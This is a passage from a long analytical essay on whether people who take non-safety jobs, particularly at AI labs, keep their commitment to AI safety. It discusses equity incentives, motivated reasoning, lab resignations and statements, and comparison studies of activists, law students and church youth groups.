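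The researchers Axios named are among the most sought-after people in the field. An ordinary product engineer has less bargaining power, and a lab lawyer may have less still. Even an engineer who could easily move between labs might find it financially hard to move to a charity. Measuring how strongly equity holds people back from safety work would require comparing departures to safety organisations with departures to rival labs, before and after large amounts of equity vest. No such figures appear to be public.

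People may also move to another lab because they are concerned about safety and think the new employer is more careful, because they want to earn more, or for both reasons. A list of job changes can't separate these motives, so it would be unwise to count every move from OpenAI to Anthropic as evidence of commitment.

### Why public resignations don't give a rate

The best-known cases are resignations, but counting them leaves out people who stay or who leave quietly. Suppose 300 people took non-safety jobs at a lab in the hope of reducing AI risk. In one year, three resign publicly over safety and appear in the newspapers, 27 leave without giving a reason, and 270 stay.

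The three public resignations, 1% of the group, may undercount the people who left in protest, because some of the 27 who left quietly may have had the same reason and preferred not to say so. The resignations also don't measure lost commitment, since giving up money to warn the public is a sign of commitment. The people who have stopped caring are probably among the 270 who stayed or the 27 who left quietly. Depending on how many there are, the yearly rate of losing commitment could be 2% or 60% with the same three public resignations.

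In reality we don't know the 300 either. No lab publishes how many of its staff arrived with concerns about AI risk, and people who join for other reasons may become worried later. The number of resignations that reach the press also depends on journalists and luck. Coxon's post had over 115 million views, but an equally sincere message to 40 colleagues would have left no public record.

A training programme could get better evidence from its own alumni by asking them, when they join a lab, for their start date, the length of any cliff and their vesting schedule. It would not need to ask how much the equity is worth. If departures are rare just before a cliff or a large vesting date and common just after it, people are probably waiting for their shares.

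Anthropic's listing offers an unusual chance to compare employees' stated plans with what they later do. The basic 180-day lock-up ends around the middle of May 2027, when many employees will be freer to sell their shares than ever before. A programme could ask its alumni at Anthropic about their plans this winter, then ask the same people again in late 2027 to see how many of those who said they were waiting for the money have left.

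## Whether working at an AI lab changes a person's judgement

Someone who joins an AI lab planning to move into safety work later may decide after a few years that the lab is doing enough good. If she has learned something that justifies this, she has changed her mind about methods and her values haven't drifted. But she has spent those years earning shares in the company and working among people who believe in it, so even she will find it hard to tell whether her new opinion is well founded.

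A lab employee's opinion of her employer matters more here than her opinion of AI, because staff and critics often agree about how dangerous AI is. Olson's *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?* reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. So8res, an outside critic, takes the same danger seriously but argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that the company's behaviour isn't sensible even given its leaders' view of the world.

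### Selection, learning and motivated reasoning

Lab staff may think better of their employer than outsiders do because the people who applied already approved of it. This selection effect doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Staff may also have learned something inside, for example that managers quietly delayed a release over a safety problem. Or they may be engaging in motivated reasoning, judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion they would like to be true. An employee has several reasons to want her company to be good for the world, including her shares, her friendships at work and her wish to see herself as a good person.

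A programme could start to separate these explanations by asking people to rate a company before they apply and again two years later. Suppose that, on average, outsiders who worry about AI rate the company's effect on the world at 4 out of 10, 100 recruits rated it at 6 before they applied, and those still there after two years rate it at 7. Two points of the three-point gap between staff and outsiders existed before the recruits started work. Much of the third point could be due to recruits with lower opinions of the company leaving. If the 20 who resigned had averaged 3 before applying, the other 80 had averaged 6.75, so the ratings of those who stayed rose by only a quarter of a point.

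The first survey has to come early because the hiring process can also influence people. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes being unsure about joining Anthropic in 2022 until a co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks that was the moment he decided to join.

The table shows what a programme might expect to see under each explanation.

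| Observation | Selection alone | Learning | Motivated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person's rating before applying and two years later | No change | A change in either direction | A kinder view of the employer, perhaps a harsher one of its rivals |
| Outsiders receive the information that staff have | No change | They move towards the staff's view | They mostly keep their own view |
| Forecasts of what the company will do | No better than other people's | More accurate | Too favourable to the company |
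| The person leaves for an unrelated reason, such as a partner's move | No change | The view lasts | The view weakens |
| The share price jumps with no news about safety | No change | No change | A kinder view, if money is the cause |

Forecasts are probably the easiest of these to collect. A programme could ask alumni inside and outside a lab whether it will keep a particular safety commitment over the next year, then check the answers. Outsiders may be biased too, since someone who has built a career on criticising AI labs has reasons to expect the worst of them.

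Giving outsiders the same information as staff is harder. External evaluators who work inside a lab come closest to having it. If they own no shares in the lab and still come to agree with its staff, money is unlikely to be the cause, but the influence of colleagues could be.

### The case for paying in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* (2024) is a short post about the employees who decide whether new models are safe to build and release. Labs pay nearly all their staff substantially in equity, which would probably lose value if a lab stopped building and releasing models. These evaluators therefore risk losing large sums if they raise the alarm. Labs could avoid this conflict of interest by paying them in cash.

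An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 on paper if a delayed release cut the share price by 10%. If her advice raised the chance of a delay by ten percentage points, giving it would cost her $50,000 on average. An evaluator paid entirely in cash wouldn't bear that cost, though the lab could still dismiss her or pass her over for promotion.

One reader replied that the change looks easy to make, so whether labs make it would be revealing. A refusal might show something about a lab's priorities, but not how much equity affects anyone's judgement. A lab could measure that effect by paying a random half of its new evaluators in cash and the others in equity, then giving everyone the same test reports and comparing how often each group recommends a delay. To have a good chance of detecting a difference between rates of 50% and 65%, it would need about 170 people per group, or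 fewer if each person judged many reports.

People paid in cash instead of shares also miss any rise in the share price. If an evaluator had taken cash equal to the value of a colleague's shares at Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer, the colleague's shares would have been worth more than three times as much as the cash by the November listing, ignoring any return on the cash. Some good researchers who care about both safety and money might choose capabilities work instead.

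The proposal covers only risk evaluators, so it wouldn't help most people in non-safety jobs. A product engineer who holds shares in the company still decides whether to raise a concern, sign an internal petition or stay in her job, even though she doesn't approve releases.

Equity can also make a warning more credible. If an employee calls for caution that would reduce her own wealth, her colleagues can't easily accuse her of self-interest. Someone who gives up equity to speak, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, sends an even stronger signal. This probably works better inside a company than outside it. In a later discussion of the same question, one participant observed that the public struggles to tell what is in a lab's interest, and that many people think warnings of extinction are good for business. The participant thought it was better to have no stake when speaking publicly,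 but that inside a company an employee could usefully tell colleagues that the safer choice would cost all of them money.

### The exchange with Joe Carlsmith

That discussion took place in November 2025 under a post by Joe Carlsmith, who had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he announced that he was joining Anthropic to work on the character of its Claude models. His new job is closer to safety than a product engineer's, but the questions about his pay apply to both jobs.

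A reader who had argued for cash pay in 2024 asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity, since his work might lead him to conclude that further training or release was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and thought it affected many employees outside safety, especially the leadership. He said it could lead an employee to misjudge the evidence, or to judge it correctly and still choose what was best for her as a shareholder. He added that refusing equity would help a lot but wouldn't remove the problem, because people also want to protect their salaries.

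He still planned to accept the equity for the time being. The money could go to charity, but he also wanted security, the freedom to fund his own projects and the means to help his family or raise children. He acknowledged that he was giving weight to his own interests. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. He would give up the equity if he later decided he should.

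The weakness of this plan is that when Carlsmith reconsiders, he will have worked at the company for years and will own more of it. He could reduce the problem by writing down now, before he has much to lose, what would make him sell or resign. He did raise many of the objections himself before taking the money, which is probably more than most new employees do.

Another Anthropic employee, who held equity and had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, was less worried. This person had argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money and couldn't remember ever thinking about their own shares while doing so. A reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed this was a risk and that outsiders had no particular reason to believe them, but remained confident that equity was a tiny part of their bias. Other influences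 seemed much larger to them, such as their colleagues, a secure and respected job, and even the decision to live in Berkeley or San Francisco.

A further reply argued instead that if colleagues distort a person's judgement more than equity does, she should plan how to resist their influence and also refuse the equity. That seems right, since the smaller bias can still do harm.

The employee also conceded that money promised to charity remains a source of bias. A pledge may even increase a person's stake in the company's success. The employee said that Anthropic offers relatively early employees a 3:1 match on donations of up to half their equity, and later employees a 1:1 match on up to a quarter. If an early employee has $4 million in shares and pledges $2 million, charities can expect $8 million with the match. If the share price then falls by 10% and the company pays its match in shares,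 she loses $200,000 on the part she keeps and the charities lose $800,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $400,000 and the charities nothing. If she cares about the charities as much as about herself, the pledge has made her stake two and a half times as large.

The employee thought that a personal pledge made little difference because colleagues with vastly more equity would support similar causes, so anyone who wanted those causes funded already had almost as strong a reason to want Anthropic to succeed. By the same reasoning, a safety charity that hopes for donations from Anthropic employees has a stake in the share price, so people in the wider AI safety field aren't an entirely neutral group to compare with lab staff.

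A pledge is also weak evidence of individual commitment if the company encourages it. When Anthropic hired Vendrov, a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov agreed without knowing whether the job offer depended on his answer.

### Accounts from former employees

The clearest first-hand account of motivated reasoning comes from Shaya Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until around the end of August 2026. He worked on computer use (training models to operate a computer) and then led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh (2026) wrote in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he had begun to question the company's effect on the world while working there, but he added, "I didn't fully appreciate the extent of my own motivated reasoning until I left."

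He believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that their altruism is part of the problem. If they are convinced that their company will handle AI more responsibly than its rivals, they have a moral reason to keep it ahead, which makes compromises on safety easier to justify. They also have a reason to think badly of OpenAI, because trusting it would weaken the case for racing against it. People who see themselves as altruists find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work may be doing harm.

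Zarkesh now thinks he was too prejudiced against OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, a Chinese news report on the letter. He had described Anthropic's culture as a hive mind while he still worked there, but that didn't make him notice this prejudice. This suggests that a survey asking staff only about their own employer could miss much of the bias.

His change of view after leaving is what motivated reasoning predicts, but it could have other causes. Over the next three months he had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, people in AI safety and journalists, who may have taught him something or only passed on their opinions. Rival companies had also come to share more of Anthropic's concerns, which may have justified a more favourable view of them. And someone who has resigned has a reason to believe that resigning was right. He still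 credits his old employer with real sacrifices, including a delay to its next large training run, so the letter doesn't read as though he was determined to find fault.

Vendrov remembers a different kind of influence. By November 2022, weeks after joining, he doubted that the company's alignment research would work for more powerful models. He put the doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant, the company's leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he tended to like his own theories too much. In December he still felt that the work didn't matter, but he couldn't win any of the debates and decided he needed to work harder and find better arguments.

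An outsider can't tell whether Vendrov was learning or giving in to pressure. A newcomer who keeps losing arguments to well-informed people often ought to change his mind. But Vendrov stopped trusting his own disagreement without coming to share their views. He also warns that he was in a junior role for a short time, wrote down very little and remembers the most emotional moments best. Anthropic had about forty employees then and has thousands now.

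Long hours may make it harder to keep an independent view. When Vendrov told his manager he wasn't getting to work on the projects he cared about, the manager advised him to work more hours so he could do both. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argued that working long hours at a lab among people on similar pay damages a researcher's judgement about safety. His example, a researcher who offered to read his outline of the problem but never found the time, shows little more than that the researcher was busy.

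A reader replied to Ellen that a lab and its employees influence each other. The reader argued that beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so an employee who keeps arguing that AI is dangerous can change what colleagues think. The reader added that managers may take a worried capabilities engineer more seriously than a safety researcher, who is expected to worry. 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Ellen, writing that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best step for some of its readers. Neither reply included evidence about which influence is usually greater.

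Mrinank Sharma worked on safety, including defences against the use of AI in bioterrorism, so his resignation is useful here only for comparison. He left Anthropic in February 2026 after two years. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma (2026) wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) described the pressure as the safety team's, but Sharma wrote that it affected the whole company, and he saw the same difficulty in wider society. He gave no examples in the letter, and confidentiality agreements prevented him from sharing the internal documents where he had gone into detail. He seems to have known what mattered to him and had trouble acting on it, whereas Zarkesh came to think that his own judgement had been wrong.

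### Evidence from Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies were still willing to express concern in public by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development.

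akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list from the day of the launch, counted 1,134 signatories, of whom 867 gave their names. There were 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Roughly a tenth of Anthropic's staff had therefore signed. The others may have disagreed, missed the statement or preferred not to sign petitions.

The list doesn't show how many signatories had non-safety jobs, because it gives job titles for many people but not all, and the most common title, "Member of Technical Staff", could describe either safety or capabilities work. Some clearly did have non-safety jobs, including several members of OpenAI's pretraining teams, a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic, and a network engineer at Meta. If these people were already concerned about AI when they joined, working at a lab hadn't removed their concern or their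 willingness to express it.

But most of them risked little by signing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist were among the signatories at launch. Both companies then published supportive responses, as The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reported. Their employees therefore had little reason to fear that a manager would object. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, which suggests that some of them expected repercussions.

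The wording also made it easy to sign. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, an enthusiastic commentary, praised the statement for asking only for preparation and for leaving out the full extent of the danger. People could support it even if they didn't think it was time to slow down. The statement didn't ask any company to act alone either, so it posed no obvious threat to the value of one lab's shares relative to another's.

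A signature is weak evidence of commitment because a person can sign in a minute and do nothing else all year. A programme with a loose rule would still count it as public advocacy. Seventy signatories also left a public comment, which takes more effort and shows more of what they think.

The statement is even weaker evidence of whether staff judge their own employers fairly. It describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and a signatory could agree with that and still believe her employer was right to keep racing. Carlsmith and Coxon shared a concern about the pace of AI and both signed, but they made opposite decisions about working at Anthropic. Carlsmith had joined the year before with a careful argument for accepting its equity, and Coxon resigned in September.

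A better test would be to ask staff about a specific proposal that helps one lab and hurts another. Zarkesh gives a possible example. OpenAI has published figures on how well its models predict text, and labs could use such figures to agree on how fast to advance. He thinks OpenAI published them in good faith but notes that it may also expect to benefit from a system based on them. A researcher could ask signatories at OpenAI and Anthropic, along with outsiders who know the field equally well, to rate several such proposals. If each group of staff preferred the proposals that favoured its own employer, and the outsiders shared neither preference, it would be hard to attribute the difference to the staff's knowledge of AI.

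## How friends, colleagues and identity sustain or erode commitment

Colleagues at an AI lab may change what a person thinks of the company, but in most other non-safety jobs, the people who might keep someone interested in AI safety are outside work. In a reply to Joey Savoie, Todd wrote that he expected social ties and identity to predict who stays in EA better than how dedicated people claim to be. He expected someone who works at an EA organisation, for example, to be more likely to stay than someone who says they will give away half their income but has no good friends in the community.

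If the same is true of AI safety, the people someone spends time with after starting a non-safety job may matter more to her lasting commitment than how strongly she feels on her first day. But committed people also look for committed friends, so it is hard to tell how much those friends help sustain commitment.

### Friends, labels and workplaces

Suppose an engineer at a payments firm has dinner once a month with two friends who work in AI safety. They tell her about new research, so she keeps up without trying. One mentions that a small institute needs an engineer, weeks before it advertises the job. When she says she has applied, they are pleased. If the dinners stop, she can still read papers and job boards, but she has to make herself do it after work, and nobody will notice if she doesn't.

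Savoie thought the closest ties, such as those with best friends, partners and close co-workers, mattered most. Michelle Hutchinson, who volunteered for the Centre for Effective Altruism as a student in 2011, wrote in the same discussion that befriending a few very altruistic people had made a huge difference to what she did. She doubted that everyone on the 2011 team would have become so involved without meeting the others.

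One of Savoie's readers offered a guess about how a short lapse could become permanent without the person intending it. Someone does less for a while, perhaps because work is busy, and starts to feel like an impostor at EA events. They then go to fewer events, see less of their friends there, lose motivation and do even less, which makes them feel more like an impostor.

Publicly identifying with a cause makes it awkward to abandon. An alumna who has told her relatives, her colleagues and a journalist that she is trying to reduce the risks of AI will have to explain herself if she loses interest. Todd thought that someone the media had presented as an effective altruist was much less likely to drop out.

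But people can also keep a label after they stop acting on it. Harvard Law School's *Drifting Law Students* draws on 153 interviews, many with students who had wanted to become public-interest lawyers, roughly meaning lawyers for people whom the legal system serves badly. Many still strongly identified as public-interest lawyers while applying to large corporate firms. As they settled into those firms, they often described withdrawing from civic life. The label may have made the change easier, because it let them feel that nothing important had happened. An AI safety alumna could likewise keep calling herself part of the field for years after she last did anything for it.

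A new workplace also brings new ideas of success. People at a safety institute admire a colleague who finds a dangerous flaw in a model, while people at a bank admire one who gets promoted early. At the bank, an engineer who leaves at five to work on a safety project may look unambitious. Families can add to this pressure. Savoie's fictional Alice became a consultant partly because her boyfriend's family would approve of a normal job.

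### Moving, marrying and having children

The people in Savoie's sample drifted for a mixture of reasons, but for many of them a large factor was a life change, such as starting work after university, moving to another city, changing jobs, marrying or having children. One reader pointed out that these events don't explain much alone, because plenty of people move and stay involved. The reader compared them to blaming a breakup on a move when the real reason is not liking the other person enough to try long distance. A fuller explanation would be that someone moved, knew nobody there who shared the goal, and lost motivation without a group.

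A move therefore probably weakens commitment in stages. For the first few months, finding a flat and learning a new job take up the person's evenings. By the end of that time they have missed months of their old weekly meeting, and they spend their free evenings with new friends who have never heard of AI safety. Someone who moves to a city with an active AI safety group may lose little commitment.

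Partners affect how a couple spends its money and free time. A reader knew someone whose partner was unhappy that they weren't aiming for a highly paid profession, partly because the partner's family wanted a high earner. The reader called dating outside EA "dangerous", which another reply described as a bit cult-like. Dating only within EA would also be impractical as a rule, since one participant put the community at 70% men and 26% women. The same participant suggested that a partner need not be an effective altruist as long as they support the sacrifices involved, which seems sensible for AI safety too. A partner who finds the subject dull but is happy to look after the children on Saturdays probably helps more than one who agrees about the risks but resents the time it takes.

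Children take up far more time than a move, but they don't necessarily make people drop out. In 2020 Todd saw no major sign that the parents he knew were dropping out, though most of the community was still under 35. He thought going from university to work was also a very big transition.

Other people's reactions can help erode commitment. One mother told Savoie's readers that after she had a baby, people assumed she had lost interest, including some who had known her for years. They asked whether she wanted to be a stay-at-home parent, which she found insulting. She wondered how many opportunities she had missed because of such assumptions.

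Suppose ten members of a local group have children, and three of them lose interest. The organisers stop telling all ten about openings, and four of the other seven gradually lose touch. Anyone who later counts will find that seven of the ten parents dropped out, and having a child will seem to have caused all seven departures. The organisers will then be even more confident in writing off the next parent. The same could happen to someone who takes a job at a bank, if her friends in AI safety conclude that she now cares only about money.

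Savoie agreed that it was clearly wrong to assume any parent would drift. The parents he had spoken to had thought unusually hard about what children would change. He also didn't count the expected changes in a couple's life as drift if they had always planned to have children. He suggested judging an absence by a person's longer record, since two weeks away matters much less after several years of involvement than after one week.

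### Reasons people give for leaving

West asked about 20 people who knew about retention in EA, mostly organisers of groups outside universities, why members leave. They moderately agreed that the main reasons were being unable to contribute, not fitting in or falling out with someone, major life events such as a move or a child, and burnout or poor mental health. They said people stayed for their friends, for career benefits, to have an impact, to learn, and because they had responsibilities or got recognition for their work. These explanations are second-hand, and organisers may know little about members who left quietly.

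Being unable to contribute is the reason that most obviously applies to people who can't get a safety job. It can apply even if they keep their friends and care as much as before. Someone rejected by every programme might still enjoy the company of people in AI safety but find it increasingly painful to hear about their work.

For a thesis on value drift, a student who worked at an organisation promoting EA interviewed 18 people about their own and others' involvement. Participants had to have identified as effective altruists for at least six months, either at the time or in the past, and to have acted on it, for example by volunteering or going to a local group. The student recruited 16 through EA Facebook groups and two through referrals. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, and the student looked for common themes instead of testing a fixed hypothesis.

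Fifteen of the 18 said they had not drifted significantly away from EA. Asked why they or others might leave, 15 mentioned losing connection with the community and 12 mentioned competing values. Ten thought that starting a family might reduce, or had already reduced, someone's interest. Seven mentioned conflict with the community.

Of the 18 people, three reported drifting, and all three were among the eight with careers outside EA. The other ten had EA-related careers. If careers made no difference, all three would be in the group of eight about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence that ordinary jobs carry more risk, and these three may have chosen such jobs because their interest was already fading. The student offered another explanation, that people in ordinary jobs have to find time for the community after work and may tire of it.

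One of the three had temporarily left a city with a large EA population. "I was with people who were different," this person said, "and different parts of me took over." After they returned, hearing what others were working on made them feel they weren't doing any good themselves, and they became involved again. This is the clearest case in the thesis of surroundings changing someone's commitment, because the commitment weakened when they left and recovered when they returned.

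Another interviewee described people who look for work in the field, don't get hired, stay in their traditional jobs and "just kind of give up on it." This is the group that matters here, though nobody interviewed them.

The thesis can't show that belonging to a group prevents drift, because it has almost nobody to compare the members with. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees belonged to a local group, and the other four had contacts online or at work. Some hoped to work for an EA organisation, which gave them a reason to sound committed to an interviewer who worked for one. But the student noticed that people with less positive feelings about the community limited their involvement without seeming to change private actions such as donating. Contact may therefore matter less for someone who supports AI safety with a monthly donation than for someone who hopes to do research or move into the field.

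### Whether friends cause people to stay

Measures of engagement partly reflect whether someone has already begun to leave. People who are losing interest go to fewer events and see less of the people there. If researchers find that people who attended few events were more likely to have left a year later, low attendance may have been an early sign of leaving rather than its cause.

People also choose their friends, and their commitment to AI safety can affect whom they choose. Suppose two alumni join insurance companies. Lena is determined to return to AI safety, so she joins a reading group and makes friends there. Mark has started to lose interest and doesn't join. Five years later, Lena is still contributing and Mark has stopped. The reading group may not explain the difference, because Lena might have kept contributing without it and Mark might have stopped even if he had joined.

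Todd's samples can't settle this. Nearly all the speakers at the 2014 retreat stayed involved, but most of them had jobs at EA organisations, so we can't separate the effect of their friendships from that of their jobs. A researcher could test his view by comparing alumni who said they were very dedicated but had no friends in the field with alumni who had several friends there but said they were only moderately interested. If the second group stayed longer, Todd would be right about what predicts staying, though the friends might still not be the cause.

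Rethink Priorities' *Engagement*, an analysis of the 2020 EA Survey, has a much larger sample. Of the 1,834 people who rated their own engagement from 1 to 5, 48% chose 4 or 5. People in one of 22 cities with many effective altruists had about 1.6 times the odds of reporting a higher level (95% interval 1.3 to 1.9), after adjusting for age, gender, time in EA and several other characteristics. This may be partly because company keeps people engaged, but keen people also move to those cities, sometimes for EA jobs.

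People who first heard of EA from someone they knew had odds about 1.2 times those of people who gave another source or couldn't remember. The interval ran from 0.9 to 1.6, so there may be no difference.

How long people had been in EA was by far the strongest predictor of how engaged they were. Long-standing members may have become more engaged over the years, or the less engaged ones may have left before 2020. A newcomer who isn't very involved yet would probably become more engaged if the first explanation is right, but soon leave if the second is.

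Departures can make the setting that loses more people look better. Suppose 100 people join in a big city and 100 in small towns, and in each group 50 are highly engaged and 50 are only mildly engaged. Everyone who is highly engaged stays, but 10 of the mildly engaged people leave in the city and 30 leave in the towns. A later survey would find that 56% of the remaining city members are highly engaged (50 of 90), compared with 71% in the towns (50 of 70).

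Rethink Priorities acknowledged this difficulty, noting that it could follow the average respondent through only 1.3 surveys. Its figures describe who was engaged in 2020 but can't show who had left or what would have kept them.

David Moss, another of Savoie's readers, had interviewed effective altruists for a research project and noticed a clear difference between people who had joined because their friends were involved and people who had always held such views. Those who had joined through friends were often in senior positions at EA organisations, not on the margins as one might expect, while those who had always held the views were often working independently on whatever they thought best. Moss expected people who had joined through friends to be much more vulnerable to drift once their social surroundings changed.

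If he is right, a fellowship's most sociable and best-connected alumni could change the most when they take a job elsewhere. Someone who worried about AI alone for years before meeting anyone else in the field may need less support. One person interviewed for the thesis thought they would practise effective altruism "on a desert island".

To test whether contact itself helps sustain commitment, a programme could offer regular calls with people in AI safety to a random half of its alumni in ordinary jobs. Detecting a fall in the yearly exit rate from 20% to 10% would take about 200 people in each half, so several programmes would have to combine their alumni. Studying people who moved for reasons unrelated to commitment, such as following a partner to a new city, would cost less but provide weaker evidence.

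### Volunteers for Freedom Summer

In 1964, students applied to spend the summer registering black voters in Mississippi, and some of those accepted then withdrew, which gave the sociologist Doug McAdam an unusually good group to compare with those who went. McAdam found the application files in Atlanta, including those of 720 people who went, according to a review of his book in Contretemps. The files recorded applicants' attitudes before the summer, so he didn't have to rely on what people remembered twenty years later.

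A 2008 summary of McAdam's *The Biographical Consequences of Activism* (1989) describes a follow-up of 212 Freedom Summer volunteers and 118 people who had withdrawn from the project. Both groups had been politically active before the summer and held similar attitudes. Afterwards the volunteers were more active, and the gap widened. Those who stayed in contact with other volunteers were the most active. In the long run, volunteers were more likely to belong to political organisations, and members of these organisations were more likely to still be active.

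This suggests that the summer gave people friends, who drew them into organisations that kept them active. But activists also meet old friends at protests and meetings, so continued activity could explain the contact. The groups also differed from the start. *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*, a review of McAdam's book, reports that those who withdrew had fewer connections to other people and groups involved in the project. The volunteers may therefore have stayed active because of friendships they already had, which would make the summer itself less important.

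Twenty years later, 48% of the volunteers and 33% of those who had withdrawn were active in a social movement, but the size of this gap is also uncertain. With samples of this size, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 26 percentage points. McAdam reached 29% of the volunteers and 49% of the 241 people who had withdrawn. If the people he didn't reach in each group were half as likely to be active as those he did, the true figures would be about 31% and 25%.

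Long commitment hurt the volunteers' careers and marriages. They started full-time work later, earned less and divorced more often than those who had withdrawn. The volunteers earned less partly because they looked for work in activism.

A fellow who finishes an AI safety programme and then takes an ordinary job resembles the volunteers, who also went back to other lives after an intense shared experience. An applicant rejected by every programme is closer to those who withdrew, because both missed the experience and the friends that came with it. Unlike them, though, the rejected applicant did not choose to miss it and may want to do the work more. Even among those who withdrew, a third of the people McAdam reached were still active two decades later.

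Shared work for a good cause doesn't always have the same effect. McAdam later studied Teach For America, which recruits graduates to teach in poor areas, and called the contrast with Freedom Summer "curious" in a lecture reported in Hamilton College's *Doug McAdam Speaks on the Civic Effects of Teach For America*. An AI safety fellowship offers a stipend and career benefits, so it is arguably more like Teach For America than Freedom Summer, whose volunteers faced violence in Mississippi.

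### Law students who wanted public-interest work

*Law Student Idealism and Job Choice* (Erlanger, Cahill and colleagues, 1996) came closer to studying people who couldn't get the job they wanted. It used questionnaires that students at the University of Wisconsin Law School filled in before starting in 1973, in their second year, and in 1985. Of the 128 students whose first jobs were known, 68 had initially shown some interest in work for social reform. Only 14 of the 68 (21%) began their careers in legal aid, as public defenders or at non-profit organisations.

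Public-interest jobs were scarce, so many of the other 54 may have had little choice. The table shows how the 68 differed, leaving out students who didn't answer a question.

| Students with an initial interest | Number | Took a public-interest job |
|---|---|---|
| Joined a social action programme at law school | 13 | 39% |
| Joined none | 44 | 16% |
| Had taken part in a demonstration at college | 40 | 35% |
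| Had not | 23 | 0% |
| Women | 29 | 28% |
| Men | 39 | 15% |
| Expected debts of $6,700 or more | 10 | 10% |
| Expected debts of $4,800–6,600 | 11 | 36% |

The social action programmes, which included work for prisoners and for a community law office, gave students company and experience. Only 13 of the 68 students had joined one, and the difference could be due to chance. The keenest students may also have been the most likely to join. Research at two other law schools supports the idea that company helps. At Harvard, Robert Granfield concluded that associating with like-minded students was perhaps the most useful strategy for those who kept their ideals. He also met a student who found her work with poor clients rewarding and radicalising but still joined a large firm.

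Taking part in protests at college predicted law students' first jobs better than anything else, including how much interest they had expressed before law school. Past action may also be a better guide than enthusiasm to which of a programme's fellows will stay committed. But Erlanger and colleagues note that an earlier, larger survey doesn't fit this pattern well. Of the 285 lawyers it covered in a federal legal aid programme, 73% had not been politically active at all as students.

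The later careers are more discouraging. In 1985, nine years after most of the class had graduated, only three of the 17 people who had started in public-interest jobs were still in one. Two people had moved into such work from a traditional first job, and both had been among the most interested students at the start. That is about 2 of the 54 interested students who had begun elsewhere, or 4% (interval 1% to 13%).

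Savoie had doubted that people would move into altruistic work after years in an ordinary career, and hardly any of these law students did. This should concern anyone who takes an ordinary job as a temporary step, though AI safety may be easier to enter from industry than legal aid was from a law firm in the 1970s.

The other students may not have stopped caring. Erlanger and colleagues recorded jobs, not unpaid cases or donations, and they warn that lawyers who had left public-interest work may still have served poor clients. Erlanger and Klegon's *Socialization Effects of Professional School*, an earlier study of the same class, found that attitudes changed much less during law school than critics claimed, and recommended looking at the job market as well. Many of these students may have resembled Tomasz, who would take a safety job tomorrow, more than Daniel, who has lost interest.

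Others may have found work that suited them better. *From Idealists to Hired Guns*, a five-year study of students at elite law schools who at first preferred public-interest jobs, recommends giving students more chances to reflect on their professional identity, partly so that more graduates end up in jobs they find satisfying. By that standard, someone who discovers during a fellowship that she dislikes research, then becomes a happy engineer, isn't a failure, especially if she keeps donating.

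### Church youth groups

A teenager who leaves home loses her religious youth group even if she keeps her faith, much as an AI safety fellow loses her cohort when the programme ends. Each then has to find a new community in a place where few people may share her beliefs.

The study of Baptist youth groups that West compared with EA divided former members by how involved they had once been.

| Earlier involvement | No longer moderately or highly involved | No longer highly involved |
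|---|---|---|
| Engaged disciple | 8% | 42% |
| Enthusiastic follower | 21% | 65% |
| Normative attender | 26% | 58% |
| Disengaged prospect | 100% | 100% |

People who had been more involved were generally more likely to stay, as in EA. But the survey missed many who had left. It also relied on people's memories, so those still active in a church may have remembered being keener when they were young than they really were.

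Estimates for churches vary even more than those for EA. West mentions a survey in which 70–90% of teenagers stopped attending church within two years of finishing high school. A researcher who studied 502 people from 17 evangelical churches put retention at 95%. As with fellowship alumni, much of the difference probably comes from which people researchers could easily find.

In *More Than Just Attendance*, Halligan used a study that followed the same young people over time, so she knew who had attended a youth group before any of them left their religion. Those who had attended one in early adolescence were less likely to have given up their religion as young adults, even after she accounted for how religious they were individually. This partly rules out the explanation that devout teenagers both joined groups and stayed religious, so it is better evidence that the group itself helped. Parents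 who sent their children to a youth group may still have influenced them in other ways.

This suggests that time in a group may have some lasting benefit for someone who can't get a safety job, but people who have finished a fellowship also need to know what happens when the group is gone. West noted some evidence that people return to church in their late twenties or thirties. Alumni of AI safety programmes may also come back after several years of silence, and removing them from the mailing list after two years would make that less likely.

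## Choosing a job and keeping a commitment in it

Someone comparing two job offers can use rates of value drift to estimate how long she is likely to keep contributing to AI safety in each job. The rates are too uncertain to rank the offers by themselves, but the calculation shows which assumptions matter most and how much effort is worth putting into staying involved after she starts.

### From drop-out rates to a whole career

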